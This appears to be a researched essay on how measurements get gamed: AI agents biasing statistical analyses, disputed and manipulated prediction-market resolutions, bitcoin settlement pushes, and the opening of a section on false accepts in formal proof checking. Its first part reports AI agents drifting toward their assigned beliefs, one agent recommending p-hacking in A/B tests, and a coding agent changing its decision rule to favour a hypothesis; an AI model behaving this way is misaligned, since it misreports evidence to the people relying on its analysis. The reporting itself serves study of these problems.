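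AI agents can bias their results even when nobody asks them for a particular finding. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final model. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

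Reviewers mostly couldn't tell that the reported model had been selected from many. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and most of the human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a typical published article gives, which doesn't include the other 99 models. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone can buy a respectable analysis for either side.

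Miao and colleagues also fixed in advance the exact quantity every agent had to estimate, and a similar gap remained. This matches the evidence from economics, where preregistering the question but not the analysis doesn't seem to constrain researchers much.

A plan should also state what result would count as support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose the result closest to the hypothesis from among defensible approaches. The estimates changed little. For Claude Code, the share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be chance. But its verdicts flipped because it changed its rule for drawing conclusions from the estimates. The second agent used rules that accepted either of two results as support in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1, giving the hypothesis two chances to pass.

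This already happens in companies' A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff analyse such tests. Some staff asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. An agent's abandoned analyses are usually recorded, unlike a human analyst's, and the operators of this agent now audit finished sessions for searches of this kind.

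Ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this search when an AI model supplies the measurements. Suppose a nutrition researcher has a language model read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less. She can try fifty wordings of the instruction in an afternoon, then preregister the one that gives the best result and run the study again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet. She can't have tested her wording on that model, just as CASP's entrants can't look up a protein structure that nobody has released. But the less the new model differs from the old one, the less this protects against. If both misread the diaries in the same way, the wording she picked to exploit those errors will probably work again.

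## Who decides how a forecasting question came out, and how is that decision gamed?

Researchers who preregister a study try to fix in advance what result will count as support. People who write forecasting questions likewise need to specify what will count as the event happening, because someone will later have to decide whether it did. That official decision is called the resolution. On a prediction market, it also determines how much traders' shares pay. A "yes" share pays $1 if the market resolves to yes and nothing if it resolves to no, so people read a 30-cent price for that share as a 30% chance of yes.

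That reading assumes the market will resolve correctly, and even rare errors can spoil forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose traders expect 2% of markets to resolve wrongly, whether or not the event happened. A share in an event with a 50% chance is still worth 50 cents. But a share in an event with a 1% chance is worth about 3 cents (0.01 × 98 + 0.99 × 2), three times what it would be worth if every market resolved correctly.

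### From the question to the payout

A market needs wording that covers awkward cases, a source to consult, someone to decide the outcome and usually a way to appeal. If the question is about a cryptocurrency's price, software can read the answer from a data feed, though traders may be able to move that price, as the next section describes. Most other questions need a person to interpret the rules.

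Kalshi, an American exchange, has its own staff decide how a question came out. It handles disputes under rules filed with a federal regulator, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Staff also resolve questions at Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate forecasts without betting on them.

Polymarket's staff decided disputes too, until the company settled with American regulators in early 2022 and began handing disputes to an outside service called UMA. A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, reprinted in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, notes that using UMA helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform not subject to American rules.

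*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, describe how UMA works:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, a deposit that she can lose if the answer is wrong.
2. For a period of between two hours and two days, other people can dispute the answer by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands.
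3. The first dispute normally cancels the proposal and starts a fresh round.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal as well, holders of UMA's digital token vote, over two to four days. Votes stay secret at first, people with more tokens have more votes, and UMA fines those who vote with the minority.

Voters can choose yes, no, an even split or "too early". Few markets reach a vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or about 1%. About 1,400 of those led to a new proposal, and only about 200 appear to have gone to a vote.

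The fine for voting with the minority is supposed to make voters careful, on the theory that the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But a voter who believes the answer is yes, and expects most others to vote no, can expect to avoid the fine by voting no. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on these markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which judges win by guessing the other judges' favourite.

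Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that when the vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition. If someone manipulates the vote, traders cannot appeal on the ground that the answer is false.

### Wording that allows two answers

Strategy, the company formerly called MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoin. On 1 June 2026 it disclosed that it had sold 32 of them between 26 and 31 May. Under its rules, a Polymarket market would resolve to "yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. Cross (2026), in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, reports that the price of "yes" shares jumped to 81 cents within hours.

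Polymarket then added a note to the rules, saying that no information from the company, the blockchain or credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell to almost nothing. Proposers twice submitted "no" and other users disputed it both times, so the question went to a vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the vote went to "no". Cross puts trading in the market at $175 million, and The Defiant at more than $60 million.

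The losing traders had the better argument. The rule was about when the company sold, and the company's filing, one of the named sources, confirmed that it sold before the deadline. Polymarket's best defence is that a market has to close at some point, and on the night of 31 May nobody could have shown that a sale had taken place. A rule can require disclosure by the deadline for that reason, but this one didn't. Under Polymarket's own documentation, a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Versions of the market with later deadlines resolved to yes, but that supports neither side, because both the sale and the disclosure came before those deadlines.

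Polymarket in effect decided the market by writing its note. The voters had just read the note, knew that other voters had read it too, and faced a fine for ending up in the minority, so their 98.6% majority does not show that the answer was obvious.

In 2025, a prediction market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July led to a dispute over what counts as a suit. He appeared in an outfit that a menswear expert said met the technical definition, although most people wouldn't think of it as a suit. The market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, but this was disputed, and after nine days of argument the answer became "no". That decision was at least consistent with UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

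The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports $242 million of trading in the market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit. More than 57% of that, or about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. Everyone could already see what he had worn, so these traders were betting on the ruling, and the price was no longer much evidence of what he wore.

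Such disputes continued in June 2026, when traders in a $345 million market on peace with Iran argued over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Vague wording also lets a dishonest voter defend whichever answer pays him.

### Judges with money on the outcome

Voters had much less excuse in March 2025, when Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal before April. Trading had reached about $7 million. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "yes" as the answer. Other users challenged the proposal, but voters still chose "yes".

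Many traders called this an attack, in which a rich trader held enough tokens to decide the verdict. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) says that a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle the market. The rival explanation is that large holders who vote in most disputes didn't check the facts and voted for the answer they expected to win.

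A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other people must have voted for the false answer too. *SoK* explains that honest voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early on. Both stories could therefore be partly right, with one holder attacking and the rest being careless or afraid. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the large holder also owned "yes" shares.

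Someone who can swing a vote has a strong incentive to do so. As Liu and colleagues explain, once the true outcome is clear, shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing. A voter could buy a million of them at one cent each, for $10,000, and collect $1 million if the wrong answer wins. UMA relies partly on the idea that a corrupt ruling would lower the value of its token and so hurt the voters who hold it. But a voter with $2 million of tokens would still profit unless the token lost about half its value, and a drop that large would make the next attack cheaper.

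No rule stops people from voting on UMA disputes they have bet on. Over the past year, the Journal could link at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half the votes.

Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a UMA vote. By that count, UMA's voters decide few markets, but the reply doesn't address the conflicts of interest in the ones they do decide. The figure is also a share of contracts, not of money traded, and some of the disputed markets have been among the most heavily traded.

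The Journal's analysis shows that the opportunity for manipulation is common, but not how often anyone took it. Having a Polymarket account isn't a conflict of interest, and a small voter who had a bet may not have changed the result. But voters can bet from wallets that nobody has linked to them, so the true number of conflicts is probably higher. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

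Cross cites a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets cast about half of the tokens voted on Polymarket resolutions over three years, and that they nearly always voted together and won. They may have agreed and won because they were right, but voters who hold half the votes and agree will usually win even when they are wrong, so their record is very little evidence of their accuracy.

One voter, "Scout", has publicly defended betting on disputed markets while voting on them. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of token holders who pool their tokens, until it dismissed him in April 2026 over allegations of market manipulation. He denied the allegations but admitted that he regularly bet on disputed markets he was voting on. He argued that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, whereas he had a reason to research it properly. He is right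 that someone has to pay for careful judging, but a voter who has bet on "yes" gains from a "yes" ruling whatever he finds.

### Changing what the judges read

A bettor who can't influence the judges may be able to change their evidence. In November 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a Ukrainian town. Under the market's rules, as reproduced on the data site Struct, "yes" would win if, by the end of 15 November, any part of one road junction was red on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. "Yes" would still win if Russia later lost the junction.

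Someone at the institute coloured the junction red on its Ukraine war map, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there. The Polymarket market paid out, and the red was gone by morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that people had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, which means they had paid about a third of a cent per share.

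The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to its map on the night of 15 to 16 November. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that the false advance appeared earlier, before 10:48 UTC on 15 November. The institute removed a researcher's name from its maps on 18 November, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. Neither the institute nor Responsible Statecraft has shown that he placed a bet, so a betting motive remains a strong suspicion.

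The Myrnohrad rule avoided the trouble that Zelensky's suit caused, because anyone could check whether the junction was red and nobody had to decide what "capture" means. But such a precise rule made one employee's access to one map worth a lot of money. The institute had never agreed to this role, and told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to bettors using its maps.

Bettors have also pressured reporters. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent in Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers asked him to change "missile" to "interceptor debris", and one circulated a fake email in which he appeared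 to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Then a man who claimed that Fabian was costing his side $900,000 sent him death threats that included details of Fabian's family and a countdown.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Fabian went to the police and did not change the story, though he told another newspaper that the threats had made him at least consider revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The fake email is worrying for a different reason: it could have misled the people judging the market even if no journalist gave in.

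### Which repairs have worked?

The best evidence is for vetting the people who propose answers. UMA's members approved a list of permitted proposers in August 2025, and enforcement began on 5 September. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison.

These are UMA's own figures, but earlier records make the first one plausible. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, a community guide, says that the 40 addresses on the original list had made 96% of proposals over the previous three months. Their proposals were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. The other proposers therefore made 4% of proposals but about two-thirds of the mistakes. If the listed proposers had made every proposal with their usual accuracy, there would have been about 65% fewer mistakes.

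Nechepurenko's counts also show fewer disputes on the contracts built for vetted proposers (the percentages are calculated from the counts):

| Polymarket contract | Proposals | Disputed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard V2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| Standard V3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| NegRisk | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |
| Standard V4, built for vetted proposers | 55,132 | 144 | 0.3% |

The three older contracts let anyone propose an outcome, yet their rates differ by a factor of three, so the kind of market and the period matter a lot. The table supports UMA's claim but doesn't show how much of the drop came from vetting.

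Vetting proposers deals with routine mistakes but does nothing about the voters. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied were to proposals made too early. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires at least five proposals and more than 95% accuracy over six months. A proposal presumably counts as accurate if it matches the final resolution, so the rule rewards people for predicting UMA's rulings. Whoever proposed "yes" on the mineral deal would have a perfect score for that market.

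Bonds make careless proposals and disputes costly, but a bond that deters cheating in a $10,000 market is trivial in one worth $60 million. Liu and colleagues propose a system that would estimate, before each vote, how much someone could gain from a false answer, and go ahead only if voters had put up enough tokens to make cheating unprofitable. Anyone who thought the vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers, who could confiscate the tokens of voters who had backed a false answer.

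In a simulation on past Polymarket data, for 99% of the markets the system accepted, rewards of about $120 or less per market were enough to get voters to take part. The design depends on finding reviewers everyone trusts, and no platform has yet tested it with real money.

The timing of a clarification matters more than its existence, because a clarification is only safe if Polymarket issues it before anyone knows which side it will help. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to the requests for an answer that they affected, and in 83% of these matches the clarification came before anyone had proposed an answer. That doesn't guarantee they were safe. The note in the Strategy market also seems to have come before the first proposal, but by then the company had disclosed the sale and traders had bought based on the original rule.

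Nobody has really tried barring people from voting on markets they have bet on. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because most UMA voters are anonymous and can bet from a second wallet. An exchange that employs its judges at least knows who they are and can forbid them to trade.

Using several sources should help against a single false edit, but there is little evidence either way. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several war markets use the institute's map as the main source and DeepStateMap as a backup. The backup doesn't help if the main map is available but wrong. Requiring both maps to agree would probably have stopped the Myrnohrad payout, but it would also lead to more arguments when honest mapmakers disagree. Extra sources also add little if they copy one another. For example, one of the people pressing Fabian complained that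 an Indian news site was already quoting his report.

As its own fix, the institute now puts one note on its map while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. Waiting for the second note before settling a market would make it harder to game the market with a brief overnight edit, but would not help against an edit that the institute's reviewers missed.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called its dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. A company working on a replacement later told Bloomberg that the project was "on pause", according to Cross. In October Polymarket began testing a new system that can take answers from UMA, automatic data feeds or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for new markets to switch.

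CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) reports that exchanges regulated in the United States, led by Kalshi, handled 89% of prediction-market trading in the third quarter of 2026, up from 69% in the second. Their judges are identifiable and answer to a regulator, which removes some of UMA's problems. But outsiders could count UMA's disputes and trace its voters' bets only because both are on a public blockchain. They can't check an exchange's staff this way unless the exchange publishes its records.

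## Can traders distort the price or the event that a prediction market measures?

Even when a market has clear wording and honest judges, a trader can mislead the people who read its price. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a mayor wins re-election. A supporter who wants the mayor to look more likely to win can buy shares until the price reaches 75 cents, expecting to lose money on them. This is price manipulation, which changes the forecast but not the election. An opponent could instead bet against the mayor and then stop some of her voters from reaching the polls, expecting to make money on the bet. This is outcome manipulation, which changes the event the contract pays on.

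### Why a manipulator might improve the forecast

If the mayor's real chance is 60%, anyone who sells the supporter a share at 75 cents makes 15 cents on average. The more money the supporter is willing to lose, the more other people can earn by finding out the mayor's real chance, for example by commissioning a private poll.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target that other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on prices, because traders allow for it. If campaigns usually try to inflate prices by 10 cents, traders subtract 10 cents. But traders can't predict how far a particular manipulator's target differs from the average. More of this uncertainty makes informed trading more profitable, so more traders become informed, and prices can become more accurate on average.

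Unpredictable differences in coaching made exam marks less informative. A market can do better because, unlike an exam, it pays people to find and correct inflated prices.

The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that a market where people expect manipulators will attract more informed traders. It grants that a manipulator's purchases move the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. Even in such a market, a single push on the price can still mislead people.

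Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested in 2006 whether manipulators could distort prices in a laboratory market. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), other traders anticipated the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. But in another laboratory experiment, well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price stopped the market from combining what traders knew, and misled people who relied on it for forecasts. Informed traders can correct a price only if they have enough money to bet against the manipulator.

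Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, and placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. They found that the effects on prices faded quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that historical attempts are hard to judge without knowing how prices would have moved otherwise. An experiment with 15 bets can better estimate how prices would have moved, but it is too small to reliably detect a lasting effect.

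### An experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency called mana. At the time, users couldn't turn mana back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third group alone.

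| Time since the bet | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups (points) | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Random assignment made the events in the two groups equally likely on average, so the remaining gap was an error that other traders had not corrected.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain why a push might last. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they may stop betting against a wrong price before they have fully corrected it. In a simulation with 11 traders, only about 40% of the push was reversed. Traders may also learn from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance and sees a price of 55% may suspect that other people know something she doesn't. If she gives the price a weight of 40%, her estimate rises to 52%, and she has less reason to bet against the push.

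The push faded faster in some markets than in others. After a week, 47% of it had gone in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could consult another estimate, compared with 23% in other markets. Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the push, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Markets that had been busier over the previous day reversed about 51%, compared with 19% for quieter ones.

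The researchers had registered five such comparisons in advance. All went in the predicted direction, but only the one for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. Traders also were not randomly assigned to markets, so busy markets may have resisted the push for other reasons.

A follow-up experiment used 110 markets where users traded in a currency they could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved prices by 4 points, and prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on each of the six days with complete data. Real money therefore didn't remove the effect, although prices may have recovered somewhat faster.

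These results don't refute Hanson and Oprea, because almost nobody had a reason to correct the prices. The researchers left out any Manifold market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. Under the site's pricing rule, a trader who reversed a $2, 5-point push in a market correctly priced at 50% could expect to make about ten cents. In the follow-up, where the average bet was $15.72, the same calculation gives about sixty cents. Few people would research a question for that. The traders also had no warning that someone was pushing prices at random, whereas the theory assumes that traders expect manipulators.

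At a racetrack, by contrast, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled his bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular bettors may already have roughly agreed on what the odds should be.

A trader's push on the price will probably fade quickly if other traders have their own information, enough money to trade against it and a worthwhile profit from doing so. It can last for months if the price is most people's main evidence and correcting it earns very little. The effect is less clear in markets worth hundreds of millions. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer there, because it costs more to reverse and looks more like insider trading. If Hanson's argument holds, it should fade faster, because the reward for correcting the price would be much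 larger. Nobody has run an experiment in markets that large, which would be expensive.

### When a trader can change the event

Informed traders can't correct outcome manipulation in the same way. If the opponent keeps enough of the mayor's voters at home, people who studied the polls and bet on her lose their money, and the contract correctly pays the opponent.

Changing the event sometimes takes no effort. At the end of Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been following a prediction market about which words the company would use. He then listed bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3 so that they would count. Anyone who knew beforehand that he would do this could have made money from it, whether or not he had placed a bet himself.

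Many people can move an asset's price, which is a problem for contracts that pay according to it. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket opened trading on a contract about whether bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. An "up" share paid $1 if bitcoin's price at the end was at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new contract began every five minutes, day and night. Polymarket took both prices from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

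Suppose a trader owns 20,000 "up" shares that she bought for 50 cents each. With ten seconds left, bitcoin is slightly below its starting price, so her shares are about to become worthless. To save her bet, she buys $1.5 million of bitcoin, which lifts the price just above the starting point, and her shares pay $20,000. If she then sells the bitcoin at a loss of 0.02%, she loses $300 on that trade and makes $10,000 on the shares, before fees.

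Dai and colleagues looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price closely follows Chainlink's. In a typical five-minute period, about 105,000 shares changed hands on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Despite this volume, a manipulator only has to move the price a little at the end of the period, because the median change over five minutes was less than 0.07%.

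After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%, relative to the rest of the period and to the months before any of these contracts existed. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when "up" shares cost between 40 and 60 cents just before the close, when a small push could decide the bet. In these close contests, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. No such reversal occurred before the launch. If traders had been acting on real news, the price moves would have lasted longer.

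### Overturning near-certain bets

To find the periods most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues calculated

*push intensity = net trading in the last ten seconds / typical net trading per ten seconds earlier in the same period*

Both amounts ignore direction, so heavy buying and heavy selling score equally. The researchers labelled the top tenth of periods (1,613 of 16,073) "manipulated". These periods had scores of about 16 or more and were often at night or on weekends, when trading was quiet and typical net trading was about $18,000 per ten seconds. At those times, a score of 16 means net trading of nearly $290,000 in the last ten seconds.

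The label "manipulated" is stronger than the method supports, since some periods would fall in the top tenth even if nobody manipulated anything. But the measure doesn't use the contract's price or result, so the researchers could check whether late trading changed who won. A side whose shares cost at least 90 cents ten seconds before the close lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time in periods labeled manipulated where the late trading went against it.

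Part of that difference is built into the comparison, because any large sale tends to lower the price, whatever the seller's motive. If we also count the manipulated periods in which the late trading supported the favourite, the favourite lost about 19% of the time, still far more than 1%. Large late trades therefore often decided the result, but the evidence that people made them for that purpose comes from the timing, the close contests and the quick reversals.

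Polymarket's public records also show who made money. Dai and colleagues call a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Over two months, they made $8.2 million in manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in manipulated periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

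The $8.2 million isn't a reliable estimate of what manipulators earned. Anyone who picks the winners from 243,000 wallets will find a profitable group, and some of them were surely lucky. Lucky winners would also tend to break even elsewhere, as these wallets did. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wallets may have profited from luck or unrelated information. But the rule also misses manipulators who split their trading among many wallets.

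In their theoretical model, ordinary people who buy "up" shares also bear a cost. Bitcoin dealers can see that someone has bought "up" shares, so they suspect that a late purchase of bitcoin is an attempt to push the price up, and they raise the price less in response. If the price has dipped, an ordinary purchase of bitcoin is therefore less likely to bring it back above the starting point. In one numerical example, an "up" share that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

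### Could the late trades be hedging?

A market maker who has sold many "up" shares will lose money if bitcoin rises. She can protect herself by buying bitcoin, which might push the price up even if she doesn't intend to manipulate it.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that hedging explains these trades. First, when a share is almost certain to win, a small change in bitcoin's price hardly affects the share's value, so a market maker has little to hedge. Yet large trades often overturned these near-certain bets. Second, market makers built up their positions gradually over the five minutes, so if they were hedging, they should have bought bitcoin gradually too. But total net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and then about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds.

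The argument about near-certain bets is stronger for shares priced at 99 cents than at 90. If bitcoin's remaining price moves follow a bell curve, a 90-cent share is still about 44% as sensitive to the bitcoin price as a 50-cent share, and a 99-cent share about 7%. A market maker might also wait until the end to hedge a close contest, because the shares are most sensitive to the bitcoin price then. Hedging could therefore explain some of the late trading, but it is a poor explanation for the near-certain bets that reversed.

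Polymarket had reason to change the contract even if some of these traders were hedging. A few seconds of trading determined who got paid, and people who bought the losing shares lost the same amount whatever the traders' motive.

### Averaging the price

Bloomberg reported the first version of the study in July 2026, and Polymarket announced a new settlement rule two weeks later. From 7 August, Polymarket compared average prices over 30 seconds instead of prices at a single instant, and from 14 August it used 60 seconds for the five-minute contract. If a trader raises bitcoin's price by $12 for the last ten seconds, the closing price rises by $2 under a 60-second average, compared with $12 under the old rule.

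Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Just before the switch, the extra late trading was still about 3.3 times as large in close contests as in the rest. Afterwards, there was no detectable difference. Late trades against the favourite also stopped helping the other side, as this comparison with the contract's first two months shows:

| Price of the favourite | Underdog wins, February–April: late trades against favourite / normal periods | Underdog wins, August–October: late trades against favourite / normal periods |
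|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% / 41% | 24% / 46% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% / 29% | 16% / 33% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% / 18% | 23% / 24% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% / 9% | 12% / 13% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% / 1% | 2.5% / 2.0% |

(The researchers took the favourite's price ten seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.)

The manipulators' profits also fell. Using the same definition as before, Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets as manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the switch and $8,000 in the 79 days under the new rule.

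This comparison exaggerates the effect of averaging. The researchers chose wallets that had made money before the switch. Some of these had probably been lucky, so we should expect the group's profits to fall even if nothing had changed. A fairer test would choose wallets by their profits in the first half of the period before the switch and check whether they kept making money in the second half. Also, only 323 of the 921 wallets traded under the new rule. The owners of the others may have quit because manipulation was no longer profitable, or opened new wallets after the publicity.

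More generally, a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the new rule from anything else that changed in August. Bitcoin trading may have been different, or manipulators may have worried that researchers and journalists were watching. Polymarket also changed its fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts at the same time, so none of the three contract types kept the old rule for comparison.

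The difference between close contests and other contests is better evidence, because a general change in bitcoin trading should affect both. That difference disappeared, which, together with the results in the table, makes it likely that averaging removed most of the problem. Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute, but Dai and colleagues found little sign of that.

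### Giving the price more time to move

A longer contract gives bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size will decide fewer bets. In Dai and colleagues' model, orders arrive one at a time and some come from traders who know the asset's value. A push matters only if earlier buying and selling have nearly balanced out. If 30% of orders come from these informed traders, a push in the model can decide the bet in about 46% of cases after two orders, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty.

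Results from the fifteen-minute contract, which opened in October 2025, support the prediction. It settled by the same rule and had plenty of trading. The researchers compared Binance trading at quarter-hours, when this contract closed, with trading at other five-minute marks. They subtracted the difference that existed before the contract opened, since traders may favour round times anyway. Net trading in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The researchers detected no effect on the size of price moves and no extra reversal.

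The extra length may not explain the whole difference. If bitcoin's price moves at random, its typical distance from the starting price grows with the square root of time. Tripling the length should then leave about 42% fewer bets within reach of a small push, but the rise in late trading was 86% smaller. The fifteen-minute figures also come from earlier months, when fewer traders may have discovered the trick. Averaging looks like the better-tested remedy, because Polymarket changed the rule for a contract that people were already manipulating.

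### Which contracts should an exchange offer?

American law allows regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026, according to Dai and colleagues. The rule makes exchanges responsible for how a contract is designed, as well as for punishing manipulators afterwards. The word "readily" leaves room for judgement, because anyone with enough money can move almost any price.

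Some exchanges already use safer designs. CME Group, which runs several American futures exchanges, offers hourly contracts that settle on an average price over the last 30 seconds or minute, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on its index of 100 companies settle on prices from the closing auction, which combines many people's orders. The shortest of these options last about a week.

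None of this would help with a contract on what Armstrong says, because there is no price to average and one person controls the result. An exchange could ban him and his colleagues from betting on it, limit how much anyone can win, or not offer the contract.

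## Can a formal proof checker be fooled?

Nobody can change whether a theorem is true, whereas a trader can push a price and sometimes change the event a contract pays on. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that leaves no step to the reader's judgement, and have a program called a proof assistant check it. One of these programs, Lean, has more than 250,000 installations, according to slides from Lean's developers (2026). A small core called the kernel checks the finished proof step by step. It is supposed to reject any bad proof, even if the tools that helped people find and write it contain mistakes. AI developers can therefore reward a system for each accepted proof without anyone reading it.

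*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It doesn't certify that the formal statement matches the original English problem, or that the software reporting a success ever sent the proof to the kernel. A false accept can therefore come from the statement, the surrounding software, or a fault in the kernel itself.

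### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

One textbook exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. A group is a set of elements that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a smaller group inside it whose size is the largest power of *p* that divides 312. "Normal" is a symmetry condition that many subgroups don't meet.

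Since 312 = 2³ × 3 × 13, the candidates for *p* are 2, 3 and 13, and 13 works. By a standard theorem, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The only such number is 1, and a Sylow subgroup that is unique for its prime is always normal.

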